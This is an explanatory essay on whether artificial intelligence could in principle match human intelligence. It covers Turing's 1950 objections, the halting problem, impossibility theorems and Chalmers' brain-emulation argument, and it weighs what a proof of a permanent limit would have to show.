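# Can artificial intelligence in principle match human intelligence, and what would an argument for a permanent limit have to show?

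## The question and the ideas it needs

Human-level artificial intelligence (human-level AI) is an artificial system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, judged by what the system does. People who think such a system is possible usually argue from the brain, a physical object that already performs at the human level, or from evolution, which produced the brain without foresight. People who think it is impossible need a ceiling argument, which is an argument that no artificial system will ever match at least one human cognitive capacity. They have looked for one in mathematical logic, the physics of the brain, the difficulty of learning from data, the nature of living bodies, and consciousness.

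The question is whether logic and the laws of nature allow an artificial system to match human intelligence, given any amount of resources and time. Saying that such a system is possible is a much weaker claim than predicting that someone will build one. Much of the disagreement comes from people who treat an argument against the prediction as an argument against the possibility, or the reverse.

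### What it would take to match a person

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. He remarked that if the ordinary meaning of the words had to settle the original question, one might as well run an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

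Because the questions and answers are typed, the interrogator cannot judge by voice or looks, but can still ask about poetry, chess or anything else. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he explains that a machine playing well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

Playing the game well is evidence that a machine can think, but playing it badly is not evidence that it can't, because the machine might still do something that should be called thinking but is quite unlike what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow arithmetic. He was asking about imaginable computers, not only the machines of 1950. He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers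 with a storage capacity of around 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. That is a loose standard for matching human intelligence, because five minutes of chat leaves most of what people can do untested.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) use a more demanding standard: systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They thought uniformly human-level performance unlikely, except perhaps in a close copy of a human brain, because software already outperforms people in many fields. For example, a system that matched people at their strongest skill would have surpassed them at arithmetic long before.

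Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have as much of as we do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) showed how to do without that assumption in *The Singularity*, an analysis of the idea that machines might design ever better machines. He replaces intelligence with particular cognitive capacities that can be compared between systems, such as skill at programming or a specific kind of reasoning. The same approach helps with arguments for a permanent limit, because anyone who claims a limit has to say what it applies to.

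Chalmers also stipulates, for the purposes of his argument, that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, leaving aside whether the system is conscious or understands anything. A reader who cares mainly about inner experience can fairly object that this changes the question, but that objection is not about what machines can do.

Angshul Majumdar raises a harder objection in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for roughly the same target.) He argues that "human-level" defines nothing, because people differ enormously and nobody has fixed the tasks, their relative weights, or the time and equipment allowed. In his formal treatment, a small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system that previously qualified. This seems right for anyone who wants to certify an actual system. It matters less to the question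 of permanent limits, because a critic who says that no machine will ever do X has already chosen the task and can specify the time and tools allowed.

The vagueness matters more for the claim that AI can match human intelligence. Even if there could be a machine for each human skill, it doesn't follow that one machine could have them all. Combining the machines would still leave the task of choosing which one to use when, which is also a human skill. "Virtually all domains" therefore has to be a claim about a single system.

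### Rules, Turing machines and the computable

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. Logicians made the idea more precise in the 1930s, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as one that has finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps if followed without error, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Long division meets these conditions, but the instruction "think of a good opening move" doesn't because it requires insight.

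In 1936 Turing gave this notion an exact form, now known as the Turing machine. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules that determines each step from the current state and the symbol under the head. The University of Washington's *Turing Machine Example 2* adds one to a number using a single state and two rules. A row of n ones represents the number n. If the head is on a 1, it leaves the 1 alone and moves one square to the right. If it is on a blank, it writes a 1 and halts. When the head starts at the left end of 111, it passes over the three ones, writes a 1 on the blank after them and halts, leaving 1111, or four, on the tape. The same two rules work for a row of any length.

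Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rule table of another Turing machine, written as symbols on its tape, and follows those rules. Ordinary digital computers are finite versions of this design, which is why a new ability usually requires a new program rather than new hardware, although Turing noted that this leaves aside questions of speed.

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its correct value for every input. Many things are not computable. All possible programs fit in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can hold all the real numbers, so some real numbers have digits that no program prints. A more useful example is the halting function, which no Turing machine computes for all cases. It gives 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever.

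The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The case for it is good. Turing listed what he took to be the essential features of a human clerk at work: the clerk distinguishes only finitely many symbols, sees only a limited number of squares at a glance, and passes through only finitely many relevant states of mind, and the current state and the visible symbols determine the next step. It is a theorem that a Turing machine can do the work of any clerk with these features. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim, starting from quite different definitions and arriving at exactly the same class of functions. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, had found Church's version unsatisfactory but was persuaded by Turing's. But nobody has proved that Turing's list is correct,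 and Gödel himself later questioned the item about finitely many states of mind, arguing that a mind keeps developing as it is used.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. It does not cover brains, physical systems or even machines in general, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a number of distinguished authors who have written as though it did. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating a brain on a digital computer "follows trivially" from Church's thesis. It follows only if the brain's workings amount to a set of exact steps, or come close enough to one, and whether they do is an empirical question. A much stronger claim, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, does cover physical systems, but it needs evidence of its own.

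An argument for a permanent limit faces the same gap, because a proof that no Turing machine can do something does not show that no machine can. Imagine a Turing machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third and so on. Within two moments it would complete infinitely many steps. It could write 0 in an answer square, simulate any other Turing machine, and change the 0 to 1 if that machine stops. After two moments the square would hold the correct value of the halting function, which no ordinary Turing machine can compute. This device is hypothetical, and whether physics permits any real machine to compute more than a Turing machine can is an open question. An argument that extends the limits of Turing machines to all machines therefore needs a premise about physics.

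### Possible, feasible, reachable, soon

Four claims about human-level AI sound similar, and the weakest is that it is possible in principle. Something can be possible in principle even if nobody will ever do it. For example, the truth-table method is a standard way to check whether a formula of elementary logic is true regardless of which of its component statements are true. It works in principle for every formula, but it requires trying every combination of true and false, which takes 2^n rows for n components. A clerk working by hand at one row a second would need about twelve days for twenty components and some 37 billion years for sixty.

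A stronger claim is that human-level AI is feasible, meaning achievable with the time, energy, data and money that a civilisation could command. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals and sends out its own, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron acts on another. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model and 1,200,000 for an electrically realistic one. They estimated that rerunning a billion years of the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, and they reckoned that even another century of improvement at the usual pace would not close the gap. Such a rerun is logically and physically possible,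 but far out of reach as it stands. They added that a clever engineer could skip much of evolution's waste, which might reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, so it can be hard to tell whether a project is infeasible or only expensive.

A separate claim is that present methods will produce human-level intelligence. Proving that one method cannot do so would leave the others open. Turing believed that machine intelligence was possible but doubted that writing the program by hand was a practical way to achieve it. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he concluded, and suggested building a simple machine that could learn, like a child, and then teaching it. Chalmers also doubts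 that writing the program by hand will succeed, but he doesn't rule out any of the other methods he considers, which include machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation (simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour).

The claim that human-level AI is coming soon gets the most attention. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human being, would exist by 2000. Good was wrong about the timing, but that is hardly any evidence that such a machine is impossible. Chalmers separates timing from possibility by adding "before long" to his premises as a separate qualification, which he reads generously as "within centuries". In 2010 he thought that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but that its arrival within three decades would surprise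 him.

Human-level AI can arrive soon only if it is feasible, and it can be feasible only if it is possible, so a sound argument for a permanent limit would refute all four claims. Showing that it is not coming soon, or is not feasible, would not show that it is impossible. Whether present methods are enough is also a separate question from whether it will arrive soon, since a present method might need another century of work and a new one might be found next year.

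### Nine objections from 1950

Turing collected the reasons people gave for thinking that machines must fall short, and answered each of them.

1. *Theological.* Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people and not to machines. Turing replied that this puts an odd restriction on God, who could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and by the same reasoning to a machine.
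2. *Heads in the sand.* Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist. This, he thought, called for consolation more than refutation.
3. *Mathematical.* Results by Gödel, Church and Turing himself show that any given machine of the relevant type will answer some questions wrongly or never. But nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and to catch out one machine is not to catch out all of them.
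4. *Consciousness.* Professor Jefferson, in a lecture of 1949, would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. On that standard, Turing answered, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice we find out by asking questions, as in an oral examination.
5. *Various disabilities.* A machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had met, which were built for narrow purposes and had tiny memories.
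6. *Lady Lovelace's.* In her memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never completed, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing read this as a fair report of the evidence she had. As for the version on which machines never surprise us, they surprised him all the time, because a person who knows the rules does not thereby see all their consequences.
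7. *Continuity of the nervous system.* Nerves vary smoothly and digital computers move in jumps. Turing's answer was that a digital machine can still give the right sort of answers with the right frequencies, and an interrogator sees nothing else.
8. *Informality of behaviour.* No rulebook covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines. This runs together rules that people consciously follow and laws of nature that describe their bodies; a lack of the former is no evidence against the latter.
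9. *Extrasensory perception.* Turing considered the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, and proposed a telepathy-proof room. This one has aged worst.

The nine objections are not all of the same kind. The second expresses a wish. Jefferson could accept that a machine can do everything a person outwardly does and still refuse to call it "thinking", so his objection sets no limit on what machines can do. Even if the argument from continuity had worked, it would have applied only to digital computers, to which Turing had restricted his game, and would not have ruled out a machine with smoothly varying parts. The mathematical objection is unusual because it identifies a definite task and cites a theorem about it.

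Turing did not think that his replies to the objections proved his own view. He wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it, and that if he had, he would not have taken such trouble over the fallacies in other people's arguments. Even if all nine objections fail, a tenth could be sound, and his paper does not settle which side has the burden of proof.

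## Fixing the claim and deciding who must prove what

Each side has to support what it claims, but those who argue for a permanent limit claim much more. Human-level AI is possible in principle if at least one way of building it would work, such as machine learning, brain emulation or hardware that is not a digital computer. A permanent limit requires that every way fail, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that this never change.

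Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same asymmetry. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A single solution would have refuted him. Mathematicians found none in more than three centuries, but that did not prove him right. Andrew Wiles proved the claim in the 1990s with an argument that covered infinitely many cases at once. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the theorem among the best-known impossibility theorems.

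The lack of a proof that machines must fall short does not show that they can match us, just as the lack of an impossibility proof in 1900 did not show that a solution was possible. Defenders of possibility need positive reasons, which Turing admitted he did not really have. Chalmers offers one in his emulation argument: the brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be human-level AI. He points out that a critic can dispute any of the three steps, so a defender has to support them all.

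If a critic casts serious doubt on the second step, the argument no longer establishes that AI can in principle match human intelligence. But the critic hasn't shown that this is impossible, since the conclusion could still be true and there may be other arguments for it. In the debate about whether machines would go on to design ever better machines, Chalmers holds that opponents should say where the argument fails and proponents should argue that nothing would prevent it from happening.

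### What the critics ask for

Some critics think defenders should have to show more than possibility in principle. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." The remark comes from Fodor's dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who held that the human mind is a system of computing organs shaped by natural selection. Fodor had objected, among other things, that Turing machines cannot duplicate the human ability to infer the best explanation of something. Pinker answered in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that a mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine. Fodor's remark, made in his 2005 reply to that paper, was therefore about explaining how people think rather than building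 a thinking machine.

van Rooij and colleagues turn the remark on engineers. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation and that realising it in a machine is possible in principle. Their quarrel is with people who go from there to saying that human-level AI is inevitable, and coming soon. Building such a system, they argue, amounts to searching for it in a space of possible systems. Anyone who says that the search is bound to succeed in practice must prove that a tractable procedure for it exists, meaning one whose cost does not explode as the problem grows, and must also prove that they have that procedure. They believe that nobody can do this, because of a theorem of theirs about learning from data.

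They are right that possibility in principle does not support a claim of inevitability, but their demand for a proof is too strict for more modest predictions. In 1961 no engineer could have proved that people would land on the Moon within the decade, but there were decent reasons to expect it. Fodor's remark concedes that human-level AI is possible in principle and complains that this claim does not matter much. Whether it matters depends on the opponent. The claim is enough to answer someone who says that the laws of nature forbid human-level AI, but it helps very little in an argument with someone who predicts it in five years.

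Other critics do take on the heavier burden of proof. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis, which they call "modal and universal," that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence. They argue that many popular tests of AI systems are badly flawed, but say this does not vindicate their thesis, because such failures concern particular tests that went wrong in particular ways. They also say their thesis is compatible with brain simulation being possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the mathematical models needed to do it.

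Human-level AI could be possible in principle and still never be built, so a critic can argue for a permanent ceiling without finding a law of nature that forbids such AI. The critic would have to show that the practical barrier will last forever, which may be harder than finding such a law.

### Five tests for a permanent limit

A ceiling argument concludes that no artificial system will ever match some human cognitive capacity. It must prove nearly every part of that claim, and if it relies on a theorem, it must also show that the theorem applies to real machines. These requirements give five tests, which come from the logic of the claim rather than from the literature.

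1. *Does it name a capacity?* It has to be something that people can do and that an observer could check. "Machines will never truly be one of us" fails. So does Jefferson's objection about consciousness, since it can grant the machine the whole performance.
2. *Does it spare humans?* A limit that applies equally to people does not put them ahead. For example, Yampolskiy has argued that people could not keep perfect control of a superior intelligence by giving it explicit orders. His proof relies on self-referential paradoxes, rather like the order "disobey this order". Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to attempts at self-control.
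3. *Does it close every route?* Some moral philosophers conjecture that no code of morality could agree with our moral intuitions in all circumstances. If they are right, a machine that gets its morals from a rulebook will sometimes go wrong. Whether a machine could pick up moral judgement from examples, as children largely do, is a further question.
4. *Is the obstacle permanent?* High cost and past failure are not enough. Chalmers acknowledges that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and that the pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions and were disappointed. He thinks this should lower our confidence significantly. It doesn't show that the difficulties are insuperable.
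5. *Do its formal assumptions hold in the real case?* According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. It would be a mistake to conclude that no machine can be a good general learner, because real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, some methods can do better than others once the problems have more structure.

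An argument that fails one of these tests hasn't proved a permanent limit on artificial intelligence, though it may still have proved something important, such as a limit on one way of building machines.

The third and fourth tests are demanding because the critic concludes that no machine will ever match human intelligence. A critic who thinks they demand too much can make a narrower claim, for instance that no digital computer will match us or that present methods won't get there. Passing the tests doesn't require inspecting every machine that anyone will ever build. Mathematicians routinely prove things about every member of an infinite class, and one of the best-known proofs of this kind is about computers.

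### Running the halting problem through the tests

Solving the halting problem means computing the halting function, and so telling in every case whether a program stops. Many cases are easy, but running the program isn't a general solution, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose somebody has written a program, H, that always gives the right answer. It is then easy to write another program, D, that contains H. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is that P stops, and stops if H's answer is that P runs forever.

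If D is given its own text, it loops forever when H answers that it stops, and it stops when H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases. Since H could have been any program, no program solves the halting problem.

This result passes the first test because it specifies the task exactly. It also passes the fourth, because the proof does not depend on the speed of the hardware, the amount of data or the skill of the programmers.

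On the third test, the result covers everything a Turing machine can do, including every program on an ordinary computer, whether a person wrote it, a learning method produced it or it emulates a brain. It leaves open a physical device that can compute more than a Turing machine, if physics allows one.

The fifth test is less straightforward, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and real computers have finite memories. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^n possible configurations. If it has not stopped after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. A bigger computer could therefore determine whether any such machine ever stops by waiting that long. But with only 300 bits, this could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So for real machines, the problem is solvable in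 principle but can take far too long in practice.

On the second test, the result does not establish a ceiling. People would have an advantage only if they could give the right answer for every program. Suppose a program tries one combination of a, b, c and n after another and stops if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's claim. It never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find that out. Another program could look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 implies that no such number exists, but more than 280 years later mathematicians still had no proof, so they could not say whether that program stops.

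People can fall into traps like D as well. No one can truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?", because either answer would be false. A bystander can correctly say which answer the person will give, but a second machine can do the same for the first machine.

No single case of the halting problem defeats every machine. For any given program and input, either a trivial program that always prints "it stops" or one that always prints "it runs for ever" will give the right answer. The theorem rules out any one program that is right about all cases. That supports Turing's reply to the mathematical objection.

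None of this proves that people are no better than machines at the halting problem. If human thought does something that no Turing machine can reproduce, the halting theorem does not apply to us. But a critic would have to show that human thought does this, and the halting theorem does not help. Arguments from Gödel's theorem are attempts to show it.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

The halting problem is one of many impossibility results that bear on AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty, some proved and some only conjectured, and sort them into five kinds.

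Limits on deduction include the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which extends it to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. As a result, no program can recognise in advance every program that would harm people. Induction is limited because finite experience fits many different theories. Sometimes even unlimited data would not be enough, because different causes produce exactly the same observations. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this indistinguishability. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess to his young daughter may be a bad player or may be letting her win, and his moves alone might not tell you which.

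Trade-offs arise when it is impossible to achieve several desirable things together. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The remaining kind is intractability, where a problem can be solved in principle but requires more resources than anyone could obtain.

Most of these results rule out some kind of perfection, such as a method that is right about every program, a voting system with every desirable property, or an explanation that is both fully accurate and fully comprehensible. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can guarantee with 100 per cent certainty that an AI system is safe, though probabilistic guarantees are possible. Such limits matter a great deal for safety, but much less for comparing AI with people, who make mistakes in logic, generalise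 badly from limited experience and face the same trade-offs.

None of the proved results on the list identifies a cognitive task that people can do and machines cannot. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour that achieves its goals is computable, and they were not looking for a ceiling below the human level. Still, anyone using these theorems to argue for such a ceiling would also have to show that people escape the limit in question, which looks unpromising for most of the theorems. Intractability may be the best candidate, since a brain could perhaps have some way around resource demands that no method of building a machine can meet.

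### Digital computers and other artefacts

Many of the best-known arguments against machine intelligence are about digital computers, or about a particular style of programming them. Chalmers points out that human-level AI does not have to be a classical computer, or even a computational system. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he allows that the brain is a mechanical system. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denies that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols, but he allows that it may be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps a network of simple connected units. Chalmers replies that if either of them is right about the brain, they have given us no reason to think that people could not build artificial systems that use the same processes.

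A successful argument against digital computers would not establish a limit on artificial systems in general, but it would still be important. Nearly all work on AI uses digital computers, so decades of research could not reach its goal without a different kind of machine.

An argument that no artefact could match human intelligence needs a much bolder premise. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not wholly mechanical, perhaps because a non-physical mind affects what it does. If nobody could emulate or create such a mind, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism (the view that consciousness is not physical), but he sees little evidence that the brain is non-mechanical. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

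Defenders can also cheat by stretching the word "artefact". If it covers a human brain grown in a tank from living cells, then the possibility of human-level AI follows almost immediately from the existence of human brains, and few critics ever meant to deny that AI is possible in this sense. Chalmers uses DNA as a rough test of what is biological. He counts a brain with non-biological parts in its cognitive system as artificial, and says it is not obvious whether an enhanced but wholly biological brain should count as AI. It seems fairest to leave out the wholly biological cases, since a defender who relies on them is no longer arguing about the claim that critics dispute.

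### A ceiling just below the human level

A critic who accepts that machines can come close to matching us but insists that they must stop just short has to explain why the limit falls there. Chalmers, answering people who accept human-level AI but doubt that anything could go further, sees little initial plausibility in the idea that our ability to create intelligence happens to end at exactly the human level. He also says it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence. A ceiling below the human level is odder still, because human brains are already above it.

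The explanation for such a ceiling has to be a difference between brains and everything that people could build. A general limit on how intelligent a physical system can be would not explain it, because if brains are physical systems, that limit has to be at or above the level of the most intelligent brain.

One possible explanation for a ceiling just below human intelligence is that the builders are human. If no mind can design its equal, the ceiling would be just below the designer's level, and its position would not be a coincidence. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth that rules out self-comprehension, where comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it.

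But making something does not require understanding it. Chalmers notes that human-level intelligence is now usually created by biological reproduction, which parents manage without knowing how a brain works. Brain emulation would copy an existing design, and machine learning and artificial evolution can produce systems that nobody has designed in detail. Our inability to understand ourselves might prevent a programmer from writing a whole mind by hand, but it is hard to see how it would block these other methods.

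However, the argument from coincidence works only against critics who think that machines can nearly match human intelligence. A critic who thinks that machines entirely lack some human capacity, and always will, has no coincidence to explain, but still has to say what brains have that no artefact could have.

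## Building the case from the brain

A human brain already performs at the human level. If it is a physical machine, and an artificial system can reproduce how it works, then an artificial system can match it. Chalmers turned this idea into his emulation argument, which has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.

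He concludes that there will be human-level AI before long if there are no defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

That conclusion is a prediction. Deleting "before long" would not turn it into a claim about possibility, because "we will have the capacity" still predicts what people will manage to do. The second premise has to become a claim about the laws of nature:

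1. The human brain is a machine.
2. The laws of nature allow an artificial system to emulate this machine.
3. An artificial system that emulated it would be human-level AI.

It follows that the laws of nature allow human-level AI. Defeaters no longer matter, since a war that destroyed every laboratory would not change those laws. The new second premise is also easier to defend than the old one, because it can be true even if nobody builds the scanner, pays for the computer or finishes the work within centuries.

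### Whether the brain is a machine

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and clocks are both machines in this sense. Calling the brain a machine therefore doesn't imply that anyone designed it or that it runs a program. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine mainly because every organ of the body appears to be one, and the brain seems to be no exception.

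The evidence is strong for single nerve cells. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre, and used them to calculate the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. The fairly regular effects of strokes, drugs and anaesthetics on thought are weaker evidence, because someone who believes in a non-physical mind can accept all of them. They can compare the brain to a radio, which distorts the music when it is damaged even though the musicians are somewhere else.

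The most serious way to deny the first premise is Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is not physical but still affects what the brain does. Both claims are necessary, because if consciousness were non-physical but had no effect on behaviour, a machine could reproduce the behaviour without it.

Even a non-physical mind that acts on the brain would not be enough to block the argument. Suppose such a mind nudges certain neurons. If the nudges depend in a regular way on the state of the brain and the earlier states of the mind, a program could in principle model them. If they are random, a random number generator with the same probabilities could replace them. The dualist needs another kind of nudge, such as a free choice that follows no rule and has no fixed probabilities, or one governed by a rule that no artificial system could follow. Chalmers thinks that even if consciousness helps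 cause behaviour, there is little reason to suppose that nobody could emulate its role.

He also allows that people might create non-physical processes artificially. Parents already bring new minds into the world by making new bodies. A dualist who accepts this has to explain why a mind could attach to a body that grew in a womb but never to one that people built. Turing asked a similar question about souls.

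Cartesian dualism has a consequence that somebody could check. There should be places in the brain where neurons fire and the surrounding chemistry and electricity don't account for it. Nobody has found such a place, but nobody has traced all the signals in a working human brain either, so the failure to find one counts for less than it would after a thorough search. The evidence makes the first premise likely. A reader who is convinced on other grounds that the mind moves the brain from outside can still reject it, and the argument has nothing further to offer that reader. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the same premise in 1961 for a quite different reason, which he drew from Gödel's theorem.)

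### Deutsch's principle

Chalmers supports the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that simulating all the microphysical processes in a machine amounts to emulating the machine. The first claim is a form of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object on which someone could do an experiment. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, because every possible result has the same probability for both when they are prepared in matching ways. "Finite means" excludes a computer that does an infinite amount of work in a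 single step.

An ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard in classical physics, the physics that preceded quantum theory. Classical quantities such as the position of a ball vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than any numbered list could hold. A Turing machine's possible inputs fit in such a list, so the machine can only approximate the system. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, given what physicists knew about the forces of nature, it could simulate every real finite system perfectly. This computer can do certain tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it can't compute any additional functions of whole numbers.

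Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, give a version of the thesis on which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. That would be enough to emulate a brain, because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

No one has proved either version, and Deutsch didn't think logic or mathematics could. Logic permits both a device that computes the halting function and a world in which nobody could build an adding machine. Calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow objects whose behaviour matches arithmetic. He compared his principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute because it doesn't specify how to measure energy. Physicists test such a principle indirectly, and they give it up if a theory that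 contradicts it survives crucial experiments.

There are some candidates for such a theory. Copeland and Shagrir describe a 1981 result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can start from computable conditions and produce behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. It is an open question whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. István Németi and his colleagues have designed, on paper, a computer that stays on Earth while its user flies into a slowly rotating black hole. Because gravity makes time pass at different rates for the computer and the user, the computer could run for ever within a finite stretch of the user's time, and so settle whether any given program stops. Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe violates even the strongest physical thesis they consider,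 but they think it premature to assert that thesis and regard the weaker ones as unsettled too.

Toby Cubitt and two colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This result is not a counterexample, because a computer might still be able to simulate each of these materials, just as it can run any program step by step without being able to determine whether the program will ever stop. An emulated brain would likewise have to produce what a person might do next, but nobody running it would need to know in advance everything the person will ever do.

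### What makes a physical system computable

The logician Robin Gandy proved that a few assumptions about the physical world are enough to make it computable. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, set them out as follows:

- The laws are the same everywhere and at all times.
- A finite region can be in only finitely many states.
- Influences travel at a limited speed.
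- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a blank resting state.

These are enough because we can divide space into equal cubes, each with finitely many possible states. Influences travel at a limited speed, so a cube's state one moment later depends only on its own present state and those of nearby cubes. One finite table can therefore list what happens next in every case, for every cube. A Turing machine can apply this table repeatedly to calculate the state of the whole system after any number of steps.

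Arrighi and Dowek show that the proof fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For instance, if a cube could hold any whole number, the rule for how it changes could contain the answers to the halting problem.

Quantum theory conflicts with the assumption of finitely many states, since even the simplest quantum system has a continuous range of them. Arrighi and Dowek instead assume that any measurement of a finite region has only finitely many possible outcomes. With some further technical conditions, they recover Gandy's conclusion. Without such conditions, the rules of quantum theory permit a process that computes the halting function. Whether physics is computable can therefore depend on which physical theory is considered, and *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats the question separately for each theory.

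The emulation argument doesn't need the whole principle. It would be enough if computers could simulate a human brain, even if they could not simulate black holes. If brains turned out to use a process that no Turing machine can simulate, an artificial system might use the same process, as Chalmers says in reply to Penrose.

### Three objections from Landgrebe and Smith

Landgrebe and Smith reject the argument from Deutsch's principle for three reasons. They call themselves strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul. They also do not claim that the dynamics of a brain would be uncomputable if somebody knew them.

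One objection is that the principle is only a conjecture, and that physics offers very incomplete models of nature, suited with few exceptions to artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch would agree that the principle is a conjecture. Physicists have no theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so nobody can derive the principle from a complete set of laws. But it doesn't follow that we know too little physics to understand a brain. Ordinary quantum theory accounts very well for atoms and chemical bonds, and most of what is missing concerns conditions very unlike those inside a skull. It is harder to get from good laws for small parts to a usable model of something as complicated as a brain.

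To use the quantum description of a brain, someone would need its Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that determines how the system changes over time. They would also need to know the starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles and to describe its surroundings, since the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Landgrebe and Smith's next objection is that we have no such models and cannot measure the initial conditions.

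They are right about this, and could have put it more strongly. Under quantum theory, nobody can measure the complete state of a single unknown object, because each measurement gives limited information and generally disturbs what it measures. The state would be little use to an ordinary computer anyway, because a full description of only 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2^300 numbers, far more than any computer could store. So nobody could actually simulate a brain particle by particle. At most, the idea of such a simulation supports the claim that the laws of nature allow such a machine, whether or not anybody could find out how to set it up, and their thesis allows for that.

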